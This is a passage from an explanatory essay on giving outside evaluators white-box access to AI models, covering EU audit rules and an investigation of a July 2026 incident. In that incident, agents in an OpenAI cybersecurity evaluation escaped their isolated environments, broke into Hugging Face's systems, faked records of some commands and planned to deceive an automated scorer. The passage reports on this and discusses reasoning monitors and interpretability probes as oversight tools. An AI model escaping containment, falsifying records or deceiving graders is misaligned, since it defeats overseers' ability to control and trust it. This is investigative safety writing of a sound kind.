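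Tlaie and Farrell argue for giving outside evaluators more access. They point out that EU law already requires audits of very large online platforms, with access to source code and relevant data, and outside assessment of high-risk medical devices. Developers reasonably worry about theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. Evaluators can avoid this risk by running white-box methods on the developer's machines without being able to download anything. Tlaie and Farrell discuss secure hardware and legal agreements that would support this. In 2025 they described evaluation at the developer's offices as the preferred format but not yet feasible.

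Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators assess models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. For monitoring after release, they also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. This access would help a great deal with behavioural tests, but the list doesn't specify activations or gradients, so a developer could provide everything on it and still leave outsiders unable to check a claim about the model's internals.

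As a partial substitute, Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same text and reading its activations. This could flag text that any model would represent as dangerous, but it can't reveal a motive or a hidden trigger that exists only in the closed model.

### What investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Henry, who builds probes, points out that the investigators worked from what the agents had written and, as far as the public reports show, never looked at the agents' activations.

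METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, couldn't run the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

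OpenAI's technical report describes reviews of written reasoning, actions and final outputs, but doesn't mention activations or interpretability. It also refers to unspecified "latest research techniques", so someone at the company may still have examined the model's internals. Henry gives the report's length as 51 pages, but the published PDF has 38, so he may have read a different version.

Henry also argues that the agents were trying to edit the written output that a monitor would read. METR did find that agents had faked the record of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale as far as it could tell. But the agents didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, where they openly discussed their plans to deceive the scoring system. OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI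 is judging its own monitor in hindsight, but the transcripts make the claim plausible. The attack is therefore a poor example of misbehaviour that only a white-box method could have caught.

Activations might have helped with the harder question of whether the agents intended to fool people. In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about tampering with transcripts always described wanting to fool the automated scorer, never people. This rules out an intention to fool people only if the agents wrote down all their motives. A probe or an NLA could have provided a second source of evidence, but that would have required running the saved transcripts through the original model again, which the investigators couldn't do.

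The investigators would also have struggled with the volume of text. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and they already had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents that made frequent mistakes. If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, an NLA that wrote a 500-token description of each token would produce 1.3 trillion tokens in total. A probe would need far less compute, but someone would first have to decide what it should detect and find examples to train it on.

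OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, although METR says that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators could study this by comparing the model's internals before and after those runs, as Anthropic did with snapshots of Sonnet 4.5, but outside investigators would need the developer to let them work with the weights.
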